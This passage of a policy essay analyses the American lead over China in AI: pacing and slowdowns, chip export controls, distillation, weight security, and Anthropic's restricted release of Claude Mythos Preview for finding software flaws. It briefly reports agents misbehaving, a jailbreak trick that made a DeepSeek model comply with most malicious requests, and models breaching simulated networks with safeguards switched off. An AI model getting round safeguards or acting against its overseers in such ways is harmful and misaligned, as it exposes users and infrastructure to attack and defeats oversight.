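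A fixed ceiling would reduce the lead more. If American companies could never use more compute than they have today and Chinese compute doubled every year, the lead would shrink by about three more months each year. How a rule defines the limit therefore matters as much as how strict it is at the start. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how much a restriction on automated research would reduce the lead.

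Delaying releases slows the follower more than the leader. If distilling American models saves Chinese companies six months, and American companies keep each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of newer models to distill. The true gap might then stay the same or widen. American companies would lose some sales, but ChinaTalk argues that those sales would not necessarily go to Chinese competitors.

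Keeping models secret for longer is not pacing in Amodei's sense, because it would not slow recursive self-improvement inside American companies. It would also make the lead look smaller than it is. In estimates based on public releases, an extra six months of secrecy could make a 6.5-month lead appear to vanish, at least until Chinese progress slowed.

Combining a compute limit with longer delays before release could work better than either alone. Suppose the limit cut American speed to 0.75 and the delays cut Chinese speed to 0.75. The lead would then stay constant while the frontier advanced more slowly. Whether release delays could slow China that much is unknown.

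### Can the compute lead pay for a slowdown?

Parrack defines pacing as running AI research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. He argues that the United States has room to do this because of its 9 to 1 advantage in computing power, and he thinks the lead in months is the wrong thing to worry about.

Part of Parrack's argument is that a leader may lose little time by going slower. OpenAI lost weeks or months to forced pauses and a cancelled release in 2026, and has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might have avoided some of this. Parrack also expects companies to use a slowdown to improve their security, without which a competitor could copy or steal much of the lead overnight. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that a long slowdown would save as much time as it takes, since OpenAI's pauses were much shorter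 than the slowdowns in the table above.

The leader's compute advantage gives it more room to slow down. Parrack estimates that a leading American company's 3.5 to 1 compute advantage over a Chinese counterpart might let it do research 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable AI. Speed rises less than compute because researchers cannot divide every problem among more machines. By these figures, the American company could match the Chinese company's research speed with 29% of its own compute. If it used twice as much compute as the Chinese company, it would still be faster and would have 43% of its compute left for safety and security.

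If American companies were already gaining on China at this rate, their lead should have grown by many months since 2023, but it has stayed at about seven months on average. Drafting probably cancels part of the American advantage, and research may be harder at the frontier than behind it. The figure of 1.9 is therefore more useful for judging what would happen if the two countries drew level than for predicting how fast the present gap would change.

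Parrack also argues that the United States could put several AI defenders against each Chinese attacker. If China used half of its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left as China for running AI systems (8.5 units against 0.5). But this assumes that the two sides' systems are about equally capable, and the extra systems might not help much against a rival that had reached superintelligence first.

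One of the three objections he considers is that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. By his figures, pooling would put China ahead of any company with only 3.5 times the compute of the best Chinese company, if that Chinese company has less than 29% of China's AI compute. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* notes that both countries' chips are divided among many companies, so China could plausibly overtake such a company by pooling. The United States would still have nine times as much compute as China in total, but it could use that advantage only if its companies could work together.

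Another objection is that export controls might fail during the slowdown, in which case Parrack's argument would no longer hold. The Institute for Progress, cited by Astral Codex Ten, calculates that allowing China to buy advanced chips would reduce the American compute advantage to about 2 to 1. By the institute's estimate of how compute translates into lead time, that ratio would give a lead of only about three months, even without any copying.

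The remaining objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. The figure of 1.9 makes this somewhat less worrying, because an American company that had fallen level with China could return to full speed and pull ahead again if it still had more compute and noticed in time.

### The case against slowing down

President Trump rejected the idea within days of Amodei's essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who manages relations with China on AI, had already said that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won (The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). He concluded, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (NDTV Profit, *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*).

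There is little sign that China would slow down voluntarily. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The dialogue with China that Bessent outlined in November contains no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

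But the calculation that allows a delay of 6.5 months already assumes that China refuses to pause. To rule out even that delay, opponents have to show that the United States cannot know how far ahead it is, or that it could not recover from a mistake.

Bessent has also suggested that executives who want a slowdown should slow down their own companies, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. But a company that did so alone could give up only its much smaller lead over its American competitors before being overtaken.

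The measurements give opponents of a slowdown a good argument. If the true American lead is four months rather than 6.5, China draws level with an America moving at half speed after eight months rather than 13. The lead can also change during a slowdown. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind in July 2026, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. A government relying on the 2025 figure could lose its lead before it realized.

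Uncertainty about the size of the lead makes a long unilateral slowdown risky, but a government could still slow down briefly if it planned on the lowest credible estimate and checked that estimate often. Most of the best Chinese models have open weights, so American researchers can test them soon after release. A government that assumed a four-month lead and wanted to keep one month in reserve could run development at half speed for six months. That would delay the frontier by only three months, far less than Amodei wants.

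Measurements of released models would not reveal a strong Chinese model that its developer kept secret. China might also have advantages that do not yet appear in any test, such as more engineers, electricity and data. If the United States slowed down, these advantages could turn into a lead before Washington noticed.

Qian finds that China's supposed advantages in talent, electricity and data matter little during a slowdown. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks. Chinese text makes up only about 1.1% of the web, and companies in both countries train largely on the same material. Qian's evidence on talent is incomplete, since 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*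 says that more and more of the top researchers who studied in China are staying there.

A secret model is harder to rule out. Chinese companies rush their models out, which suggests that they aren't holding much back now, though they might if they saw a chance to overtake. A secret project would still need many chips, and more efficient methods could only partly replace them. American companies can run more experiments and are at least as likely to find such methods, and they can also use whatever Chinese companies publish.

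David Sacks has applied the argument about China to regulation in general, saying that with so short a lead "every month counts". This does not distinguish a slowdown from much cheaper rules. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the main American safety bills of 2025, which mostly required testing and disclosure, would add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and perhaps another 1% later. The Institute for Progress estimates that losing 2% of American compute would shorten the lead by about three days.

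Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, worries that the United States could lose ground it might never regain. He sees two ways to win: making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, and reaching superintelligence first. He thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. China already leads in open-weight models. Leavy writes that users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months and that developing countries are coming to depend on Chinese technology. Once businesses and governments have built their systems around one country's models, they may be reluctant to switch.

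However, China gained that position while American companies were racing at the frontier, so their speed did not prevent it. The United States could slow its most advanced research and still publish weaker models. Leavy's objection is stronger against rules that require a developer to be able to withdraw a model, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

Losing the race to superintelligence would be much harder to reverse. Suppose American companies limited automated research and kept their present speed, while Chinese companies automated theirs and doubled their speed. China would close a 6.5-month gap in 6.5 months, even though the United States had not slowed down. If every advance then made the next one faster, even a quick return to full speed might come too late.

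More compute would also help American companies in that situation, since they could run more automated researchers. But they would have to start while they were still ahead, so a slowdown aimed at recursive self-improvement needs a larger reserve than the simple formula gives. Racing also carries an irreversible risk. Amodei wants to limit recursive self-improvement because people might lose control of the systems it produces, and speeding up later would not undo that.

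## Should the leader widen its lead, and by what means?

A leader can widen its lead by developing faster, by holding the follower back or by stopping its own discoveries from leaking. Developing faster is the riskiest, because it brings dangerous systems closer for everyone. The other two give the leader more time without bringing those systems closer. In November 2026 the United States tightened its controls on rented computing power, and reports of delayed Chinese models followed within days. Critics argue that leads in AI do not last, that the controls help China's chip industry grow, and that no lead will ever seem large enough.

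### Three ways to widen a lead

Suppose an American company is on course to build a dangerously capable AI system on 1 January 2029, and a Chinese company is on course to build its equal six and a half months later. The table shows how these invented dates would change if the United States sped up by six months, or if China lost six months:

| What happens | United States | China | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
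| Nothing changes | 1 January 2029 | Mid-July 2029 | 6.5 months |
| The US speeds up, and China does not | 1 July 2028 | Mid-July 2029 | 12.5 months |
| The US speeds up, and China gains half as much | 1 July 2028 | Mid-April 2029 | 9.5 months |
| The US speeds up, and China keeps pace | 1 July 2028 | Mid-January 2029 | 6.5 months |
| Chip controls or better security cost China six months | 1 January 2029 | Mid-January 2030 | 12.5 months |

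Speeding up gives the United States a lead of more than a year in the best case, but the dangerous system also arrives six months sooner, leaving everyone less time to prepare. If the United States then pauses for six months to make the system safe, the pause ends in January 2029 with its lead back to its original size. It may still have gained something, because a month of safety work done late may be more useful than one done early. That benefit depends on the United States stopping and the follower not speeding up.

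China would probably speed up, since its companies learn so much from American models. If it keeps pace, the lead does not grow, and both countries get the dangerous system half a year early.

Delaying China by six months produces the same 12.5-month lead without changing when the United States could develop advanced AI. The United States can then use part of that lead for safety work, delaying its own system.

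Holding the follower back can also speed up the leader. Jake Sullivan, US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who used to build AI systems for the US government, explain why in a Foreign Affairs essay, reposted by Kritik Bakis as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Export controls, they argue, act as a hidden subsidy to American companies, because weakening their strongest competitors attracts private investment. Much of that money pays for more AI development. Better security, by contrast, slows the leader a little, as OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2026 when they moved staff and effort from research to security.

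Chip controls also widen only the national lead, and leave American companies as close to each other as before.

### Anthropic's case for a lead of 12 to 24 months

In its May 2026 paper on 2028, Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months with three policies:

1. *Close the loopholes in export controls.* Governments would act against chip smuggling, Chinese use of foreign data centres and gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment.
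2. *Stop distillation.* Congress would make clear that large-scale copying of American models is illegal, and companies would share what they know about the copiers.
3. *Promote exports of American AI.* Other countries would build on American chips and models before Chinese ones could establish themselves.

The first policy holds the follower back and the second stops leaks. The third adds little to the capability lead, but it takes foreign customers away from Chinese companies. Anthropic does not ask for faster research. It still expects the lead to keep growing, because AI systems will do more of the work of building their successors and the side with more chips can run more of those systems.

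The Institute for Progress's estimates suggest that the target is achievable but difficult. A compute ratio of 16 to 1 should produce a lead of 13 months if nobody copies. If China could use only the chips it makes itself, the ratio would be 50 to 1 and the lead about 18 months at the same rate of conversion. For that to happen, the United States would have to end the rental, smuggling and legal sale of American chips to China, and China would have to run out of the ones it already has. If enforcement stopped only half of the copying and left the ratio at 16 to 1, the lead would be just under ten months, short of Anthropic's minimum.

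In Anthropic's favourable scenario, China does not match a new American model from 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set rules for AI and to repair their software before Chinese hackers have equally good tools for finding its flaws. In the unfavourable scenario, China is only months behind. Companies on both sides rush their products out, and governments hesitate to regulate them.

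Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers are less careful. In 2025, only three of the 13 top Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Delaying a less careful follower has some value even if the leader does nothing useful with the extra time.

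Anthropic would make money from all of this. In its favourable scenario, every company at the frontier is American, and Chinese companies sell AI only to a narrow group of autocracies. Anthropic would be one of the few sellers left in the rest of the world. Its arguments may still be right, but the paper presents both the security benefits and the sales as gains for democracy, and the two need to be assessed separately.

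### What export controls have done so far

Since 2022, the United States has required a licence to ship Nvidia's H100, a powerful AI chip, to China. The best Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, so the controls have not visibly widened the lead. But they may have kept it from shrinking. The Institute for Progress's figures imply that the lead would be about three months if China could buy advanced chips freely.

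The effect was modest partly because Chinese companies rented the chips they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces this to an October 2023 U.S. rule that restricted shipments of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. It was unclear whether the rule covered renting out the chips' computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

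The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, moved to close this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop anyone getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company more than the computing power of about 750 H100 chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers chips already in place, so a data centre that starts renting them to a Chinese company on this scale needs permission too.

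Nobody yet knows how strict the rule will be. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reported in December that operators already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to apply for permission to continue. BIS will decide case by case. The legal basis is also open to question. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it the necessary authority, and used to advise that its rules did not cover renting out computing power.

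The first reports of delays came a week after the rule took effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says that Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. One source thought the new restrictions could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and expects that to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. A source estimated that its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027.

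The rule cannot explain all of this. Zhipu was already behind when the rule was a few days old, and one source blamed the delay partly on American companies' defences against distillation. Moonshot's longer interval is a worst-case forecast. Zhipu also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the same week, which it claims performs as well as models three or four times its size.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that reduced distillation and reduced computing power affect different stages of development. Less distillation means less data for *post-training*, which refines a model for particular tasks, so it first slows the smaller updates between major releases. Less computing power matters most for *pretraining*, the long and expensive stage that gives a flagship model its basic abilities. If he is right, the defences against distillation explain more of the delays in 2026, and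 the effect of the new rule will appear in the flagship models of 2027.

The national lead depends on whichever Chinese company is in front, so a delay at one company does not widen it by the same amount. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it matched an American model from March. The lead would be 15 months if K3 were still China's best model in June 2027, but Moonshot has already released an improved version, K3.1 Pro. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres than other developers do. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its chips instead.

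Chinese companies are also looking for ways around the new obstacles. The Business Times reports that Moonshot is seeking computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. It also reports that Moonshot has started distilling models from Google and Meta because those from Anthropic and OpenAI have become harder to copy. Moonshot denies that K3's performance came from distillation. But if the report is accurate, preventing distillation requires every American company near the frontier to protect its models, since a follower can copy whichever models are least protected.

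### Do the controls help China's chip industry?

When American chips are scarce, Chinese companies have a stronger reason to buy Chinese ones, and Chinese chipmakers can invest the revenue in better products. *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls this a virtuous cycle and claims that years of American controls have sped it up.

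Some of the evidence supports this. Nvidia's share of China's data-centre AI chip market fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Global Times, 2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in those six months, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei has brought forward its next AI processor, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027.

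But a larger market share does not mean that China has more computing power than it would have had without the controls. Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 chips, nearly as many as Huawei shipped in total, and Huawei's chips are weaker. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 25 times as many calculations per second as Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT at the low precision often used to run models.

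Anthropic argues that the controls did not create China's ambition to make its own chips, since Beijing's largest chip programmes began years earlier. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. China cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon, and it struggles to mass-produce the fast memory that AI chips need. Even in Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang says the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time".

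Both the newspaper and Anthropic have reasons to exaggerate, since Beijing would like Washington to believe that the controls are futile and Anthropic would like it to believe that they work. Chan, who has no obvious reason to exaggerate, expects the gap to widen in the near term while China's industry becomes less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. The controls may therefore increase the lead now but reduce Washington's power over China later.

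The value of that exchange depends on when AI becomes decisive. Anthropic expects transformative systems by 2028. If it is right, two or three years of weaker Chinese computing power could cover the period that matters most, and a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry in 2035 would come too late to change the outcome. If progress is slower, the United States may use up its influence over China's chip supply before it needs that influence most. Triolo calls 2027 critical because it will show whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

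### Why weak security undoes a lead

A company may need months of work and an enormous amount of computing power to produce a model's trained parameters, or *weights*, but a thief can copy them like any other computer file. If Chinese agents stole the dangerous system in the earlier example a month after its completion, the lead on that system would fall from 12.5 months to one. The chip controls that had delayed China by six months would have had no effect on when it obtained that system.

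A leader whose model is stolen keeps some advantages. The thief still needs chips to run the model, and the leader can run more copies of it. The stolen weights also do not include all the methods and experience needed to build the next model. But if the stolen model is good at AI research, the thief can use it to catch up faster.

The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that American AI companies are easier targets than the keepers of nuclear secrets, because their models sit in networked data centres instead of classified government facilities. They think the companies' defences are often too weak to stop a capable foreign government, especially when the companies are rushing. In 2023, hackers stole details of OpenAI's AI development. That year, the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had tried to control, also leaked online and became the basis for many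 other models.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since made security a much higher priority. But over the same period, models became able to find and exploit unknown software flaws, which makes both attack and defence easier. The companies' own accounts of their improvements are not enough to establish that either could keep out a determined state.

A larger lead also makes theft more attractive, because a follower that steals the leader's best model makes up the whole gap, whether that is a month or two years. A government that widens its lead by controlling chips therefore needs better security. Speeding up development makes security harder, because it leaves a company less time and fewer staff to protect what it has already built.

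### Do leads in AI last?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, questions whether a country can gain a lasting advantage by moving faster for a while. Abiri examines the claim that the United States should put off regulating AI until it has won the race. This makes sense only if the lead lasts, regulation would slow the country significantly, and being first makes it safer even though it took fewer precautions.

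Abiri considers the first of these false. Between January 2024 and February 2025, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% to 1.7% on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. Abiri attributes the narrowing partly to falling costs. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. Knowledge also spreads through published research, leaks and people who change jobs.

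These figures stop in early 2025, just after DeepSeek's strongest release, and a small difference in score can represent months of progress. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap has not closed since. Competitors match each American advance after about seven months, but by then American companies have usually made new ones. Abiri is right that no single advantage lasts long, but American companies have kept their lead for more than three years.

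Abiri also cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies, in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. The article does not say how many of the affected companies were Chinese, so this is weak evidence that the controls strengthened China.

Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that the faster America develops advanced AI, the sooner China will have it too. Their best example is OpenAI's first reasoning model, which the company previewed in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it worked. The model's success showed that the method worked and was worth pursuing. That was the most useful piece of information, and no security measure could have hidden it. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later.

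Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-printing machines, have lasted for decades. Those leads depend on factories, huge investments and practical knowledge that nobody can download, whereas AI methods spread through papers, products and researchers. This difference is a good argument against trying to stay ahead by inventing methods faster. But AI also needs advanced chips, which come from the kind of industry in which leads last. Arbel and Tokson suggest that a sustainable lead may come from chips, data centres and power.

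Reasoning models may also limit what chip controls can do. When progress came mostly from using more computing power, the side with fewer chips had little chance. The new method behind these models gave Chinese researchers a chance to compete with their own ideas. Anthropic argues that finding new methods still takes many experiments, which require chips. Both claims fit the record so far, in which China has reproduced every major American advance, but later.

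### How much lead is enough?

People in Washington told Qian that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with slowing down. Qian doubts that the country will ever feel comfortable doing so, because the policies meant to slow China imply that, when it comes to the lead, "the larger, the better". Amodei wants the democracies' lead to be as large as possible.

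Qian thinks the problem is more psychological than technical. Americans have worried about losing to China since DeepSeek's success in early 2025, although tests keep showing that Chinese models are behind. When the tests are reassuring, people worry about something else, such as China's electricity supply or a well-known researcher who has moved back there. They then mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for capabilities. Qian warns that if Washington never deals with this fear, "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against controlling the speed of AI development.

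Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months is the lead it thinks the United States can get. Anthropic does not derive this number from the lead's purpose, so the target doesn't show how large the lead should be. In the company's favourable scenario, the American lead is already over a year and still growing, and Anthropic names no point at which the widening should stop.

A government could answer Qian by first deciding what it wants to do with the lead. Suppose it wanted to delay the frontier by six months, remain at least three months ahead, and allow two months for measurement error. It would need a lead of 11 months if China did not slow down at all. The government, or a later one, could still raise that target, but it would have to justify the increase publicly.

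### Three questions that decide the answer

Much of this disagreement comes from different expectations about the future. Sullivan and Feldman reduce these to three questions: whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether breakthroughs are easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier. The possible answers combine into eight "worlds", each with its own advice for the United States:

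| AI progress | Copying | China | What the United States should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten export controls as far as it can enforce them, protect its models, and consider a new Manhattan Project |
| Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the frontier, and slow down alone if safety requires it |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Stay at the frontier, but build defences, since any lead may be short |
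| Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Consider holding back, or use a brief lead to strengthen defences |
| Levels off | Hard | Racing | Keep export controls, and get AI into wide use at home and abroad |
| Levels off | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead to concentrate on safety and shared benefits |
| Levels off | Easy | Racing | Compete to spread American systems, since export controls help less and might even backfire |
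| Levels off | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

Sullivan was in office when the United States introduced its main chip controls, so he has a record to defend, but the scheme does not favour the controls in every case. In the last two worlds, a wider lead at the frontier is worth little because the advantage goes to whoever gets useful systems to the most people.

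The situation in late 2026 fits best somewhere between the first world and the third. Progress has sped up since 2024, which is consistent with approaching superintelligence but does not prove it. Chinese companies reproduce American models within months, but China cannot reproduce the chips. These companies are also clearly trying to build frontier models, although Xiang thinks China's strength is making practical AI cheap.

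In the third world, where copying is easy, the value of chip controls depends on why it is easy. Sullivan and Feldman consider the controls useless if China has good chips of its own. If China relies on distillation and theft, the controls can still delay it somewhat. Better security would help more, because it could make copying hard and move the United States towards the first world, where leads last longer.

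The case for developing faster is strongest in the first world, where whoever reaches superintelligence first may keep the advantage. Sullivan and Feldman think that in this world the risk of losing control also matters most, and an agreement with China to hold back is plausible, though fragile. Moving faster could also provoke China into racing if it is not already doing so. They expect that China would start almost overnight if the United States reached superintelligence.

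## Can a lead keep dangerous capabilities from spreading?

A lead can delay the spread of a dangerous AI capability, but there is little reason to think a lead can prevent it. A leader can use the delay as a head start for defence, limiting the capability to a few trusted users while they repair whatever it threatens. A leader that dominates the supply of chips and models can also decide who gets access to them, and on what terms. In 2026, Anthropic tried the first approach and the US government tried the second. Anthropic's head start led to hundreds of repairs in the Firefox web browser alone, but it probably lasted less than a year.

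### Why the leader gets there first and others follow

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why dangerous capabilities tend to appear first at the leader and then spread. It adapts the idea from a 2020 paper by Aaron Tucker and colleagues about AI systems that need less and less data.

Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper every year because chips and algorithms both improve. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy for AI doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the computation needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, every nine months. Together, these rates would cut the cost of reaching that accuracy by a factor of about 3.6 each year. The actual cost fell about as fast, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

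Falling costs have two effects:

- The *access effect* is that a given level of performance needs less money, so more people can afford it.
- The *performance effect* is that a given amount of money buys better performance, so the biggest spenders also move ahead.

Suppose one developer can spend $1 billion on training, another $50 million and a third $100,000. If a model that finds serious software flaws costs $1 billion to train, only the richest developer can train one. Once the cost falls to $50 million, the second developer can too, but by then the richest can train a much better model. Eventually the cost falls to $100,000, and the third developer can also train a model that finds those flaws.

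Pilz and colleagues use the term *critical period* for the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible users. During this time, the leader can use its model for defence, for example by finding software flaws before anyone with a weaker model can exploit them.

This does not always work. A leader may not notice what its model can do until the model is on sale. In some fields, improvements beyond a certain level of performance are of little use. Once followers reach that level, the leader can defend only with more copies of an equally good model. Some dangerous models may not need a rich developer. The protein model AlphaFold took about a thousandth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-3, so a small laboratory might be the first to build a dangerous biological tool.

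### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

The best real example of a head start is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on a simulated company network, using a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A later version succeeded in six of ten. The network had no active defenders, so these results don't show whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one.

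Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was not a member but got access through its existing relationship with Anthropic, according to Privacy Guides' *Mozilla Used Mythos to Fix 271 Firefox Bugs* (2026).

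Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. But an American leader can also use a head start for attack. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein mentions a report that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. An agency that wants to exploit a flaw has a reason not to tell the people who could fix it. A head start therefore makes software safer only if the leader reports the flaws it finds.

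### What the defenders repaired

The most detailed public figures are for Firefox. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), its developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Mythos Preview found 271 of those 423, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. One bug that Mozilla describes had been in the browser for 20 years. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had found 22 security flaws that Mozilla fixed, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (March 2026).

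Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, meaning that ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. An attacker usually has to combine several bugs to get through Firefox's layers of protection, so these were not 180 separate ways to take over someone's computer. Besides the model, the results depended on a system Mozilla had built, in which models write and run tests to check suspected bugs, and on the more than 100 people who contributed code to the effort.

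Some of Mozilla's older defences worked without anyone finding individual bugs. Researchers had escaped from one of Firefox's protected areas by altering objects that other parts of the program relied on, so Mozilla made those objects unchangeable by default. The models later tried the same kind of attack many times, and this change stopped them. Such repairs are especially valuable during a head start because they can also block attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

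Open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, was much slower to repair. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the results of scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects, up to 22 May:

| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical severity | 1,094 |
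| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Human reviewers confirmed that about 62% of the flaws they checked were serious, which suggests that the full list contains nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Maintainers had patched about 2% of that number. They usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before it is published, and most of that time remained, so Anthropic expected many more patches soon. But some maintainers had asked the company to slow its reports because they could not keep up. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and a patch protects only the people who install it.

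Anthropic also says that it and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. That total includes flaws that have not been fixed, and outsiders cannot yet check most of it because publishing details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. The bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to fixing them. A longer lead would therefore have helped defenders by giving them more time to write patches, but having more people to write them would also have helped.

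### How long the head start lasted

OpenAI came close to matching Mythos Preview within weeks. Its GPT-5.5, which AISI also evaluated in April, was the second model to complete one of the institute's full attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anthropic no longer had a monopoly, but defenders may still have had a head start, because GPT-5.5 is a closed model that OpenAI can monitor for attackers and block them from using.

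On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it knew of no developer with safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos Preview. Within ten days, Anthropic itself had publicly released Claude Fable 5, which had similar capabilities, relying on stronger safeguards to prevent misuse. The selected partners therefore had about two months before everyone else could use a restricted version of such a model.

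Attackers benefit most from open-weight models, because they can run them privately and remove the safeguards. In July 2026, AISI compared two leading Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. It used 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, and several simulated networks. The results appear in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*:

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
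|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |

AISI based its estimate of a four- to seven-month lag in cyber capability on these results. It considers the simulated networks weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so their true lag may be slightly shorter.

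If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would have matched it between August and November 2026. But the closed models in AISI's comparison were all older than Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large advance. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat that advance as quickly. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have similar models within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Together, these estimates imply a head start of between four and 14 months.

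The leaders had built more capable models by then, as the performance effect predicts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), published in December, describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Defenders who can use the newest models may therefore stay ahead of attackers who have something like Mythos Preview, but they may also face a new set of flaws before they have finished repairing the last one.

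### What happened when the government cut off access

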